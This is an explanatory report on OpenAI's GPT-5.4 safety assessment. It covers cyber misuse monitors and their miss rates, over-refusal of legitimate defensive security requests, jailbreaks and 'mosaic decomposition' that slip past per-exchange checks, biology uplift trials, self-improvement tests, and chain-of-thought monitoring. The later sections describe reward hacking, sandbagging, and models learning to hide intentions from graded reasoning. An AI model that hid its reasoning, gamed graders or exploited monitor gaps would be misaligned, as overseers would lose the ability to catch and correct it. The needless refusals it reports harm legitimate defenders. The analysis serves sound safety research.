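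The monitor's figures all date from February, and OpenAI published no new ones for GPT-5.4. It reported two measures. Recall is the share of dangerous items that the monitor catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. "Dangerous" here covers both high-risk dual use and harmful actions:

| What the monitor reads | Recall | Precision | Correct flags per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 flags |
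|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 371 | 629 |
| Model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% | 241 | 759 |

OpenAI tuned the system to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, accepting that this would sometimes block low-risk use. Even so, the monitor missed about one in nine dangerous responses and more than one in five dangerous prompts.

The test cases were unusually hard. Some were jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor, and others were on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use, where human experts can disagree. The monitor should make fewer mistakes on ordinary requests, but that doesn't guarantee better precision, because dangerous requests are much rarer in ordinary use.

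Suppose that one in 1,000 replies about cybersecurity is dangerous, and that the monitor catches 88.8% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 replies, it would flag about 89 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI did not publish the share of dangerous replies in real use or the monitor's false-alarm rate there, so outsiders can't calculate what share of its flags are correct in practice.

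The fast classifier also misses some cases, which then never reach the monitor. OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content, so up to a tenth could go unexamined. If the two stages missed cases independently at those rates, they would catch about 80% of dangerous responses (0.90 × 0.888). The real share may be higher, since a request for an exploit is probably easier to recognise as cybersecurity than a passing question about passwords.

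### What the false alarms cost defenders

A false alarm can deny a ZDR customer an answer during urgent work. On other surfaces, it counts towards the account's threshold, so people who do security work all day face the highest risk of being mistaken for attackers. OpenAI also says that large numbers of false alarms create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem for reviewers and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

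*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured a related problem, refusals by the model itself. It used 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Refusal rates were highest for requests to make systems harder to attack (43.8%) and to analyse malware (34.3%), two of a defender's most important tasks.

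The researchers tested models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open model Llama 3.3) and counted vague advice as well as outright refusals as refusing. The percentages therefore can't be taken as GPT-5.4's refusal rates. The patterns are more useful, because they show how a model can mistake defensive language for an attack. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests.

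The models refused more often when users mentioned the competition or said they were on the defending team. They refused 21.8% of requests with such a statement and 11.6% of those without one. When the researchers removed the statements from the same tasks, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust these claims because attackers often make them too.

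This is a good argument for a programme like TAC. Anyone can type "I am authorised", so the claim is weak evidence. An identity check takes place outside the conversation and is harder to fake. It also helps with automated work, where no one may be available to rephrase a refused request.

OpenAI's later *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes an example almost identical to the engineer's request, in which a user asks for an exploit for a published flaw to confirm that a fix works. GPT-5.5 gives an ordinary user either a notice about possible cybersecurity risk or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions, but it gives a TAC member the working exploit. OpenAI calls this a defensive task, so its default settings block at least some of the people it wants to help, unless they enrol.

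### What can still get through

Red-teamers and the UK AI Security Institute found ways past the earlier safeguards. OpenAI replied that the monitor is only one layer of its defence and that it would fix the gaps. It considers the remaining risk small enough for three reasons: new jailbreaks are hard to find, people who succeed still face detection and enforcement, and its bug bounty programme should help it fix publicly known jailbreaks quickly.

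The case for these safeguards depends on how independent the layers are. Account enforcement relies heavily on the monitor's flags, so a jailbreak that evades the monitor may also keep the account below the enforcement threshold. But attackers seldom succeed on the first attempt, and their failures can leave flags that identify them. The bug bounty works only for jailbreaks that somebody reports or makes public, and a criminal group would have good reason to keep one secret.

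OpenAI's list of remaining risks in the February card also includes these:

- Someone with bad intentions may pass the vetting for TAC.
- The identity-checking company may make a mistake, or a banned user may return under a new name.
- An attacker may assemble a campaign from many requests that each look low-risk. OpenAI calls this "mosaic decomposition" and describes it as under-studied.
- Experts may disagree about which category a borderline request belongs to.

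Mosaic decomposition is the hardest of these for OpenAI's design to handle, because the threat model covers whole campaigns but most of the safeguards judge one exchange at a time. The account-level checks look for patterns, but they start from flags, and requests that stay within the low-risk category may never trigger one.

### GPT-5.4-Cyber

On 14 April 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. It can also examine a compiled program for malware and vulnerabilities without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes new tiers of TAC, with GPT-5.4-Cyber reserved for the highest. OpenAI planned to expand TAC to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, but it first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

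Some of OpenAI's security partners had complained that earlier models sometimes refused dual-use questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). US government agencies could not use the new model at first. OpenAI wrote in a later post on the programme that it had since given the model to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to test its abilities and safeguards.

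OpenAI's announcement came a week after Anthropic presented Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely and was making available to only about 40 organisations. Heise's *After Anthropic Mythos* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access programme, and notes that OpenAI named no partners in its announcement.

### Should access be wide or narrow?

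OpenAI argues for wide access. Its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. If a developer chooses a few dozen partners, it will tend to choose large companies, but hospitals, small software firms and volunteers who maintain open-source code also need protection. OpenAI would rather set objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automate them over time.

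A second argument is that attackers will get similar tools anyway. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on using AI access to give defenders an advantage, points out that adversaries can use open models that are slightly behind the leading ones, steal a model or build their own. If defenders have to wait for similar tools while attackers do not, organisations become steadily more exposed, which the report calls an "offensive overhang".

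Some evidence also suggests that defenders benefit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation used GPT-5.3-Codex to find previously unknown software bugs, which it planned to disclose responsibly. OpenAI reported in April that Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws in code, had helped fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. Neither result measures how much wide access would help attackers in the same period.

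The main argument for narrow access is that an identity check shows who someone is, but not what they intend to do. With thousands of members, even a very good check will probably let in a few people it should not. A malicious person can also gain access to an honest member's account. OpenAI recognised that danger when it required individual users of its most permissive models to turn on stronger account security from 1 June.

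Timing also matters, because an attacker can use a newly found flaw at once, whereas defenders have to write a patch, test it and persuade everyone to install it. Giving a small group of defenders early access lets them repair the most widely used software before others can find the same flaws. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends favouring defenders, such as software suppliers, whose work protects many others. It also warns that very narrow access denies everyone else much of the benefit.

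In practice, OpenAI restricted access more than its argument suggested. Willison noted that anyone who wanted the best security tools still had to fill in an extra application form, which did not feel very different to him from Project Glasswing. He was right about GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI initially gave only to vetted users. The lower tiers of TAC differed more clearly from Glasswing, since individuals could verify themselves without an invitation.

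The two companies' models also differed. GPT-5.4 had been on sale for over a month when OpenAI announced the Cyber version, so attackers already had access to a more restricted form of much the same model. Anthropic was holding back a new model that it said had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems, browsers and other software. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends tighter access as a model's abilities increase, and both companies' choices were reasonable by that standard.

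OpenAI's later releases followed the same pattern. In August, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders GPT-5.6 Sol with lighter safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber for advanced attack testing. CyberScoop described the tiers in more detail.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports OpenAI's tests on advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of them, and the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%. The Daybreak Blue version answered 2%, so passing the first level of vetting made almost no difference for this kind of work. Blue may still be useful to most defenders, because these requests are not typical of the tasks OpenAI recommends it for, such as reviewing code and analysing malware.

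In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates as Critical. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws within limits that researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a few approved customers would get it at first because of concerns that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

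## How were biological risk and AI self-improvement judged?

OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. Twelve days after the launch, it reversed its biology rating for an older model, GPT-5, because of an experiment with people in a real laboratory. That experiment is also relevant to how far to trust the tests behind GPT-5.4's rating. The card's PDF shows the scores only in charts, so most of the exact figures below come from the web version's appendix of 17 March.

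### What High means in biology

A model is rated High in this category if it would give a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field.

The comparison with 2021 accounts for how much a determined person could already find online, since a model that only repeats a textbook adds little. OpenAI suspects that one of the main obstacles for a novice is practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down. All four of the card's tests are about this kind of skill, and none covers chemistry. OpenAI prioritizes biology because the potential harm is greater, and it uses the biology results as indicators for the whole category.

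### Four tests of laboratory knowledge

The scores in brackets count refusals as correct answers:

| Test | Human comparison | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 22.1% (median expert) | 41.91% | 50.37% | 46.5% (47.0%) |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% (expert consensus), 42% (median expert) | 36.73% | 42.48% | 33.64% (34.24%) |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% (expert consensus) | 74.33% | 65.00% (83.8%) | 71.67% (77.77%) |
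| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | 32.75% | 35.75% (38.85%) | 31.91% (33.11%) |

The virology questions come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists several statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one, so guessing rarely works. OpenAI gave the number of questions as 350 in the PDF, omitted it from the web version, and gave it as 322 in September.

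ProtocolQA has 108 questions about published laboratory procedures. OpenAI puts a serious error into a procedure, describes the failed result and asks how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with PhDs provided the human scores. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses subtler errors and 52 procedures that are not available online, with three questions on each. Twelve scientists with PhDs took that test.

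The tacit knowledge test is multiple choice. OpenAI wrote it with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never published it, so the model can't have memorised the answers. The questions are meant to be obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the procedure.

If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 Thinking clearly beat the listed human comparison on only one test, the virology test. On ProtocolQA, it matched the median expert but scored well below the expert consensus. It missed the TroubleshootingBench threshold by 0.65 percentage points, or about one question out of 156.

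The human comparisons are not equally demanding, because the virology figure is a typical expert's score and the TroubleshootingBench figure is an 80th-percentile expert's. In September OpenAI adopted a stricter virology threshold of 31%, its estimate of the 80th-percentile expert's score, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scores well above that too. OpenAI described the 54% on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score in March, but as their 80th-percentile score in September.

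### Why refusals count as successes

GPT-5.4 Thinking's raw score on the tacit knowledge test was nine points lower than GPT-5's, probably because of its safety training rather than a loss of biological knowledge. OpenAI trains its models to refuse or only partly answer some questions that could help someone make a weapon, and the test consists of borderline questions of this kind. The version of GPT-5 that OpenAI tested generally didn't have these restrictions.

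A refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer, and someone with a working jailbreak might still get it. OpenAI therefore reports a second score that treats every refusal and partial answer as correct. On that count GPT-5.4 Thinking reaches 83.8% on tacit knowledge and 38.85% on TroubleshootingBench, both above the human comparison. (The appendix adds that the second score also includes cases of cheating, without saying how many there were.)

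This is an upper limit, because the model would surely have got some of those questions wrong. In its own tests, SecureBio uses a less generous method that leaves out refused questions. By that method, GPT-5.4 Thinking scores about 80% on tacit knowledge, level with the experts' consensus, and about 37% on TroubleshootingBench, just over the threshold, so both scores are too close to their comparison points to show whether the model exceeds them.

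Under the thresholds OpenAI published in September, GPT-5.4 Thinking passes three of four tests if refusals count as successes, but only one if they don't. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology after it passed three of four when refusals counted as successes. The March card has no such tally and no rule for how many tests a model must pass.

OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as correct answers is sensible for a safety rating, where underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it, but the results become less informative as models refuse more. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on tacit knowledge when refusals earned no credit and 90.00% when they did, so it got credit for refusing more than a quarter of the questions. OpenAI now thinks the tacit knowledge test may be saturated and TroubleshootingBench nearly saturated, and it is considering retiring both.

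### The trial behind GPT-5's new rating

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated GPT-5 as High anyway, mainly to be ready for stronger versions. In the 17 March appendix, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not reached High.

The evidence was a randomised trial by the research nonprofit Active Site, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. They worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

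The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before being assigned to a group. Nobody received a procedure to follow or a list of materials, and participants could try each task as often as they liked.

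The five tasks used low-risk materials and together represented the laboratory work of building a virus. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person is not evidence that the models helped or hurt.

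Since so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they added after the fact. It suggests that access to AI models makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect of AI models within that range goes from cutting the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

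### What the trial shows

The trial is much closer to OpenAI's definition of High than any of the four tests, because it measured what novices managed to do with a model's help, which a score on written questions can't measure.

Most people involved expected a larger effect. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, a gain of more than about seven percentage points on the main measure is unlikely.

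Participants with access to the models used them often, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. On the one task where the researchers could check, heavier users did no better than lighter ones. People with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models became less confident that the models were helping them, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

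Another study from the same month shows how misleading computer-based tests can be on this point. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code but did no laboratory work. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high. On SecureBio's virology test, they scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Models evidently help novices answer hard questions about laboratory work, but that kind of help led to finished work far less often in Active Site's laboratory.

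### What the trial leaves open

An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 excludes a very large effect, but not a doubling. The experts' forecast of 12% and 27% is a 2.25-fold increase, which lies inside the interval. The trial didn't show the big jump in the number of people finishing that some expected, but it can't rule out the relative improvement they had in mind.

The trial's sample was so small that the result would probably not have been statistically significant even if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

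There are signs that the models did help. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The widest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models was ahead on 21. The steps are not independent, since someone who fails one never reaches the next, but the pattern fits a modest benefit better than none.

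Participants could use GPT-5 only from day 28 of 39, when many had already settled into a way of working. For most of the trial they had older models such as OpenAI's o3. OpenAI argues that GPT-5's late arrival hardly weakens the evidence, because participants had the best models of three companies and still did no better on the main measure. That is a fair argument about the models of early summer 2025, but a weaker one about GPT-5, which participants did not use in most sessions.

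Real attackers may also differ from the participants. They might be more motivated, have more than eight weeks and know how to get more out of a model. Among participants with access to models, 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. OpenAI's definition of a novice also includes people with more relevant training than many of the participants had. However, the trial left out several hard parts of a real attempt, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. These omissions mean that real success rates should be lower, but they don't establish how much a model changes those rates. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk.

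One of the trial's three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI co-founded. The Forum had a representative on the trial's advisory board, and staff from several AI companies, including OpenAI, helped with design and operations. The funders had no authority over the design, and advance registration and blind scoring left little room to influence the result. OpenAI's decision about what the result meant was more important than these ties.

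OpenAI called the trial "compelling evidence" that GPT-5 was not High, which is too strong. The trial supports the narrower conclusion that nobody has shown GPT-5 to be High and that any benefit to novices was probably modest. OpenAI has never said how large a benefit must be to count as "meaningful". The trial is enough to rule out a tenfold increase, but its best estimate of 1.42 times would be close to a threshold of 1.5 times.

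OpenAI also reasoned differently here than it did about hacking, which it rated High because it couldn't rule High out. By that rule, a trial that can't exclude a doubling would be a weak basis for removing a High rating. OpenAI argues that its framework calls for a judgement on all the evidence, in which direct evidence from people outweighs test scores. That principle is reasonable, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on one small trial.

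### Why GPT-5.4 stayed High and GPT-5.4 mini did not

OpenAI wrote that it was not reconsidering the High rating of its later, more capable models. The trial ended in August 2025, before any of those models existed, and OpenAI has reported no similar trial with GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's only evidence for that model was the four written tests. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored six to nine points higher than GPT-5 on each of them when refusals count as successes.

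Those gains are not dramatic, and the trial is a reason to doubt that better answers make novices much more capable. The High rating for GPT-5.4 Thinking is therefore a precaution, not evidence that OpenAI has seen the model help a novice in a laboratory. In September OpenAI said much the same of GPT-6 Astra, and added that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

OpenAI argued that GPT-5.4 mini is not High because it is about as capable in biology as GPT-5, which is not High either. The test scores only loosely support the claim that the two models are similarly capable. GPT-5.4 mini did worse than GPT-5 on three of the four tests if refusals count as failures, but better on three of the four if they count as successes. OpenAI acknowledged this and replied that the differences were too small to outweigh the trial.

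On the generous count, GPT-5.4 mini scores higher than GPT-5 by 5.1 points in virology, 3.4 in tacit knowledge and 0.4 on TroubleshootingBench, and lower by 2.5 on ProtocolQA. That puts it between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking, somewhat nearer to GPT-5. The September thresholds happen to group it with GPT-5 too, since both models pass only the virology test. But GPT-5.4 mini misses the tacit knowledge threshold by only 2.2 points, little more than one question in a set of 60.

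The classification of GPT-5.4 mini as below High therefore depends entirely on the claim that GPT-5 did not reach High. OpenAI limited the practical risk by giving the smaller model its full safety training, including for biology. In July it took a stricter approach to its next family of small models, treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

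### Three tests of AI research skill

A model meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement if it speeds up research about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. OpenAI's concern is that AI research could accelerate until people find it hard to keep control of the results.

The card has three tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.4 mini |
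|---|---|---|---|
| Monorepo-Bench | Make a specified change to OpenAI's own code so that it passes hidden tests | 59.33% | 54.00% |
| MLE-Bench | Win at least a bronze medal in past machine-learning competitions | About 23% | Not reported |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA) | Find the cause of a problem that once held up OpenAI's research | 4.16% | 7.5% |

Monorepo-Bench is the test closest to everyday engineering. The model starts from the code as it was before an OpenAI employee changed it, reads a description of the change and tries to make it. GPT-5.4 Thinking failed at about two in five of these changes. Because a person has already written a clear description of each change, the test leaves out working out what to do, which is often a large part of an engineer's job.

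MLE-Bench uses 30 competitions from Kaggle, where people compete to build the most accurate model for a set of data. GPT-5.4's score of about 23% corresponds to seven medals. OpenAI described this as significantly better than the earlier models it compared, but technical problems kept GPT-5.3-Codex, the model whose coding skills GPT-5.4 inherited, out of the comparison.

OPQA is the hardest. Each of its 20 problems delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and some affected large training runs. The model gets the old code and records of the experiment and has to explain what went wrong. The best score by any model was 8.33%, from GPT-5.2-Codex.

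### What a 20-problem test can rule out

GPT-5.4 mini scored almost twice as high as GPT-5.4 Thinking on OPQA, but this is very unlikely to mean that the smaller model is the better researcher. OPQA has 20 problems, each worth five percentage points, so both scores are equivalent to solving roughly one problem. The scores are also consistent with each model trying every problem six times, for 120 attempts. If so, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded five times, GPT-5.4 mini nine times and GPT-5.2-Codex ten times. Differences that small could easily be chance, especially because repeated attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

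OPQA is good evidence that GPT-5.4 Thinking could not routinely diagnose problems like these, but it doesn't show whether the model almost never succeeds or succeeds now and then. A model that could solve a quarter of all such problems would have only about a 2% chance of solving one or none in a set of 20, while a model that could solve a tenth of them would have about a 39% chance.

The implication for the threshold is less clear, because OpenAI published no human score. Each problem took a team at OpenAI more than a day, so a single mid-career engineer might fail many of them too. A review also found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test's conditions. OpenAI disclosed this only later, in September, when it explained why it had replaced the test, and it didn't say how many problems were affected. If half were impossible, even a model that could solve a third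 of the others would solve one or none about 10% of the time.

OpenAI nevertheless wrote in March that it could rule out High capability and that the model had no plausible chance of reaching the threshold. That is far firmer than its language on cybersecurity or biology, and the published evidence doesn't fully justify it. OpenAI didn't say what score on any of the three tests would have stopped it from ruling out High capability. The tests also measure separate skills, while the threshold concerns how much the model would speed up research. A model that completes three in five well-described code changes might save researchers a good deal of time even if it couldn't replace an engineer.

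The rating itself was probably right. GPT-5.4 Thinking won few medals on MLE-Bench, failed many ordinary code changes and almost never found the cause of a hard research problem. Those results don't look like the work of a capable research engineer, even allowing for the faults in OPQA.

### How OpenAI has judged its newer models

OpenAI replaced most of these tests when it launched GPT-5.6 in July. The new set includes 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Other tasks are to speed up code for OpenAI's own hardware, to train a small language model efficiently, and to improve an existing model within five hours on a single chip. OpenAI kept a revised version of MLE-Bench with 72 problems.

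None of the GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement. Neither did GPT-6 Astra, which solved 32 of the 41 debugging tasks (78.05%). OpenAI wrote that this was below its indicative threshold for High. It also pointed out that the training task was small and did not show that Astra could run the kind of training that produces a leading model. By that standard GPT-5.4 Thinking was well short of High, but OpenAI set the threshold itself and did not publish it, so outsiders can't check it.

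The first High rating for self-improvement came in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its model for the hardest projects. GPT-6.2 Sol, the more economical model released with it, stayed below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Both models are rated High in biology. In their system card, OpenAI separates assessment tests from informational ones for self-improvement, as it does for cybersecurity.

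## Can the model's written reasoning be used to catch misbehaviour?

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), can help a great deal in catching misbehaviour, but a clean CoT does not prove that the model behaved well. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor that could read GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. The two versions of the system card differ on where the reasoning had become harder to monitor. In May 2026, two months after the launch, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some of the model's reasoning during training, which can teach a model to leave out whatever a grader would dislike.

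### Why developers read the reasoning

Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test and reports that all tests now pass. A reviewer can't tell from these actions alone whether the agent thought the test was obsolete or wanted to hide a failure. The reasoning it wrote beforehand may show which. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI already monitors the chains of thought of its reasoning models and of the agents it runs internally. One target is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Apollo Research also read GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning when it tested the model for deception.

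OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. Developers train what a model tells users but normally don't directly grade its reasoning, so training does little to make the model censor it. Training also favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer, so the important steps tend to appear in the text.

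Researchers call written reasoning a fragile signal because it is a by-product of training methods that could change. Limiting its length to save time or money can lead the model to write less. A larger model can do more of its reasoning internally, without producing text that a monitor could check. Written reasoning can also drift during training. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two large reinforcement learning runs and found no material decline, but it cautioned that much larger runs might have a different effect.

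Grading a model's reasoning during training is one of the clearest threats to monitoring it. If training rewards reasoning that looks well behaved, a model can earn the reward by behaving well, or it can misbehave as before and stop writing about it. OpenAI showed in earlier research that models can learn to hide their intentions this way, so it has a policy against grading the reasoning.

Even without such pressure, the text can be incomplete, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) indicates. Guan and colleagues argue that a monitor doesn't need the text to be complete. A model doing long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the work. They therefore measure monitorability rather than faithfulness (whether the text reflects everything the model computed).

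### How OpenAI scores a monitor

OpenAI combines two rates into one score. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the behaviour in question that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without the behaviour that the monitor correctly leaves alone. Multiplying them gives g-mean², the square of their geometric mean:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Imagine 100 transcripts, of which 20 contain misbehaviour and 80 do not. This is how four monitors would score:

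| Monitor | TPR | TNR | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 18 of the 20 bad transcripts and 20 of the 80 good ones | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| Flags everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flags nothing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A monitor that flags nothing would classify 80 of the 100 transcripts correctly and look useful if judged by accuracy alone, but its g-mean² is zero. The coin flip scores 0.25, so a monitor can get a low positive score without using any information from the text.

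The score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, so it is good for comparing models but a poor guide to how reliable the flags would be in daily use. When misbehaviour is rare, most flags can be false alarms, as with OpenAI's cyber monitor.

### Thirteen evaluations of three types

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used a suite that its researchers had published in December 2025. The suite has 13 evaluations, which together cover 24 environments, or test settings, and fall into three types:

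| Type | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to detect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Add something to the task, such as a hint, and compare the model's behaviour with and without it | Whether the addition changed the behaviour | Health questions with a hint |
| Process | Choose tasks with few valid solutions and have experts list them | Which steps the model took | Competition mathematics |
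| Outcome-property | Choose tasks where they can reliably measure some property of the result | Whether the result has that property | Coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly |

Some evaluations involve ordinary work with no misbehaviour. Others test for bias, sycophancy (changing an answer to please the user) or misconduct such as lying and cheating.

The intervention tests need an extra calculation because a model may give the hinted answer even without the hint. Suppose it gives that answer in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and in 18 of 30 runs with it. The rate rises from 20% to 60%, a total effect of 40 percentage points. Dividing 40 by 60 suggests that the hint caused about two-thirds of the hinted answers, or 12 of the 18. OpenAI's score takes this ratio into account because a monitor shouldn't have to find evidence of the hint in answers the model would have given anyway.

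When OpenAI first ran the suite, it found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Scores were very low on Scruples, a sycophancy test. Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI could therefore sometimes get similar ability and more readable reasoning by replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. It calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax".

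OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions about their work, such as whether they had used the hint. This made monitoring more accurate, but mainly when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up question as well as its answer. The models disclosed less in their answers to the user than in their reasoning.

### The results in March and April

Both versions of the card compare GPT-5.4 Thinking mainly with GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI shows the scores only in charts, and its written descriptions of them changed between the two versions:

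| Tests | 5 March | 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| Whole suite | Lower than GPT-5 Thinking | Somewhat lower than GPT-5 Thinking, slightly better than GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| Health queries with missing evidence | Lower | Not among the substantial falls |
| Memory | Lower | Substantially lower |
| Impossible tasks | Lower | Higher |
| Agentic misalignment | Substantially higher, near 100% | Substantially lower |

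The rows for individual test groups are for a monitor that reads only the reasoning, with the model at medium reasoning effort. The memory test checks whether something the model remembers has biased its advice. The agentic misalignment group consists of the Anti-Scheming, Sabotage and ShadeArena environments.

The reversal on agentic misalignment matters most because this group is closest to the misbehaviour developers most want to catch. A reader of the March card would have concluded that monitors could detect agentic misalignment almost perfectly. Seven weeks later, OpenAI listed this group as one of the model's two weakest results relative to GPT-5 Thinking.

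### What OpenAI changed

The April version describes one change of method, a new filter for the intervention tests. OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the addition and 30 times without it. Under the old rule, it kept every problem where the behaviour was more common with the addition. But an addition that had no effect would still pass this test by chance on nearly half the problems, and the monitor would then have to find evidence of an influence that didn't exist.

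The new method, which OpenAI calls cross-fit filtering, has four steps:

1. OpenAI randomly splits the runs of each problem into a selection set, with 18 runs of each kind, and a measurement set, with 12 of each kind.
2. In the selection set, it calculates the hint's effect and the standard error, a measure of how much the effect could vary by chance. It keeps the problem only if the effect is more than 1.96 times the standard error.
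3. It calculates the monitor's score from the measurement set alone, provided the effect is positive there too.
4. It averages the scores of the surviving problems. If fewer than 10% of the problems show a positive effect, it treats the result as too unreliable to report.

For example, a model might give the hinted answer in 7 of 18 runs without the hint and in 9 of 18 with it. The effect is 11 percentage points with a standard error of about 16, so OpenAI would now drop the problem, whereas the old rule would have kept it. If the counts were 4 and 12, the effect would be 44 points with a standard error of about 15, and OpenAI would keep the problem.

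A problem can pass the filter by luck, and if OpenAI measured the effect on the same runs it used for filtering, that luck would inflate the result. It avoids this bias by splitting the runs and measuring the effect only on fresh ones.

Guan and colleagues show that the old rule had already produced one false alarm. On a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and the researchers were scoring the monitor on ordinary mistakes. With the new filter, too few problems remained for them to report a result.

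The new filter removes problems where the hint has no clear effect, which could also explain why the health queries no longer appear among the substantial falls. In March, OpenAI wrote that the model had used the hints on these queries but its diagnoses had not become more accurate.

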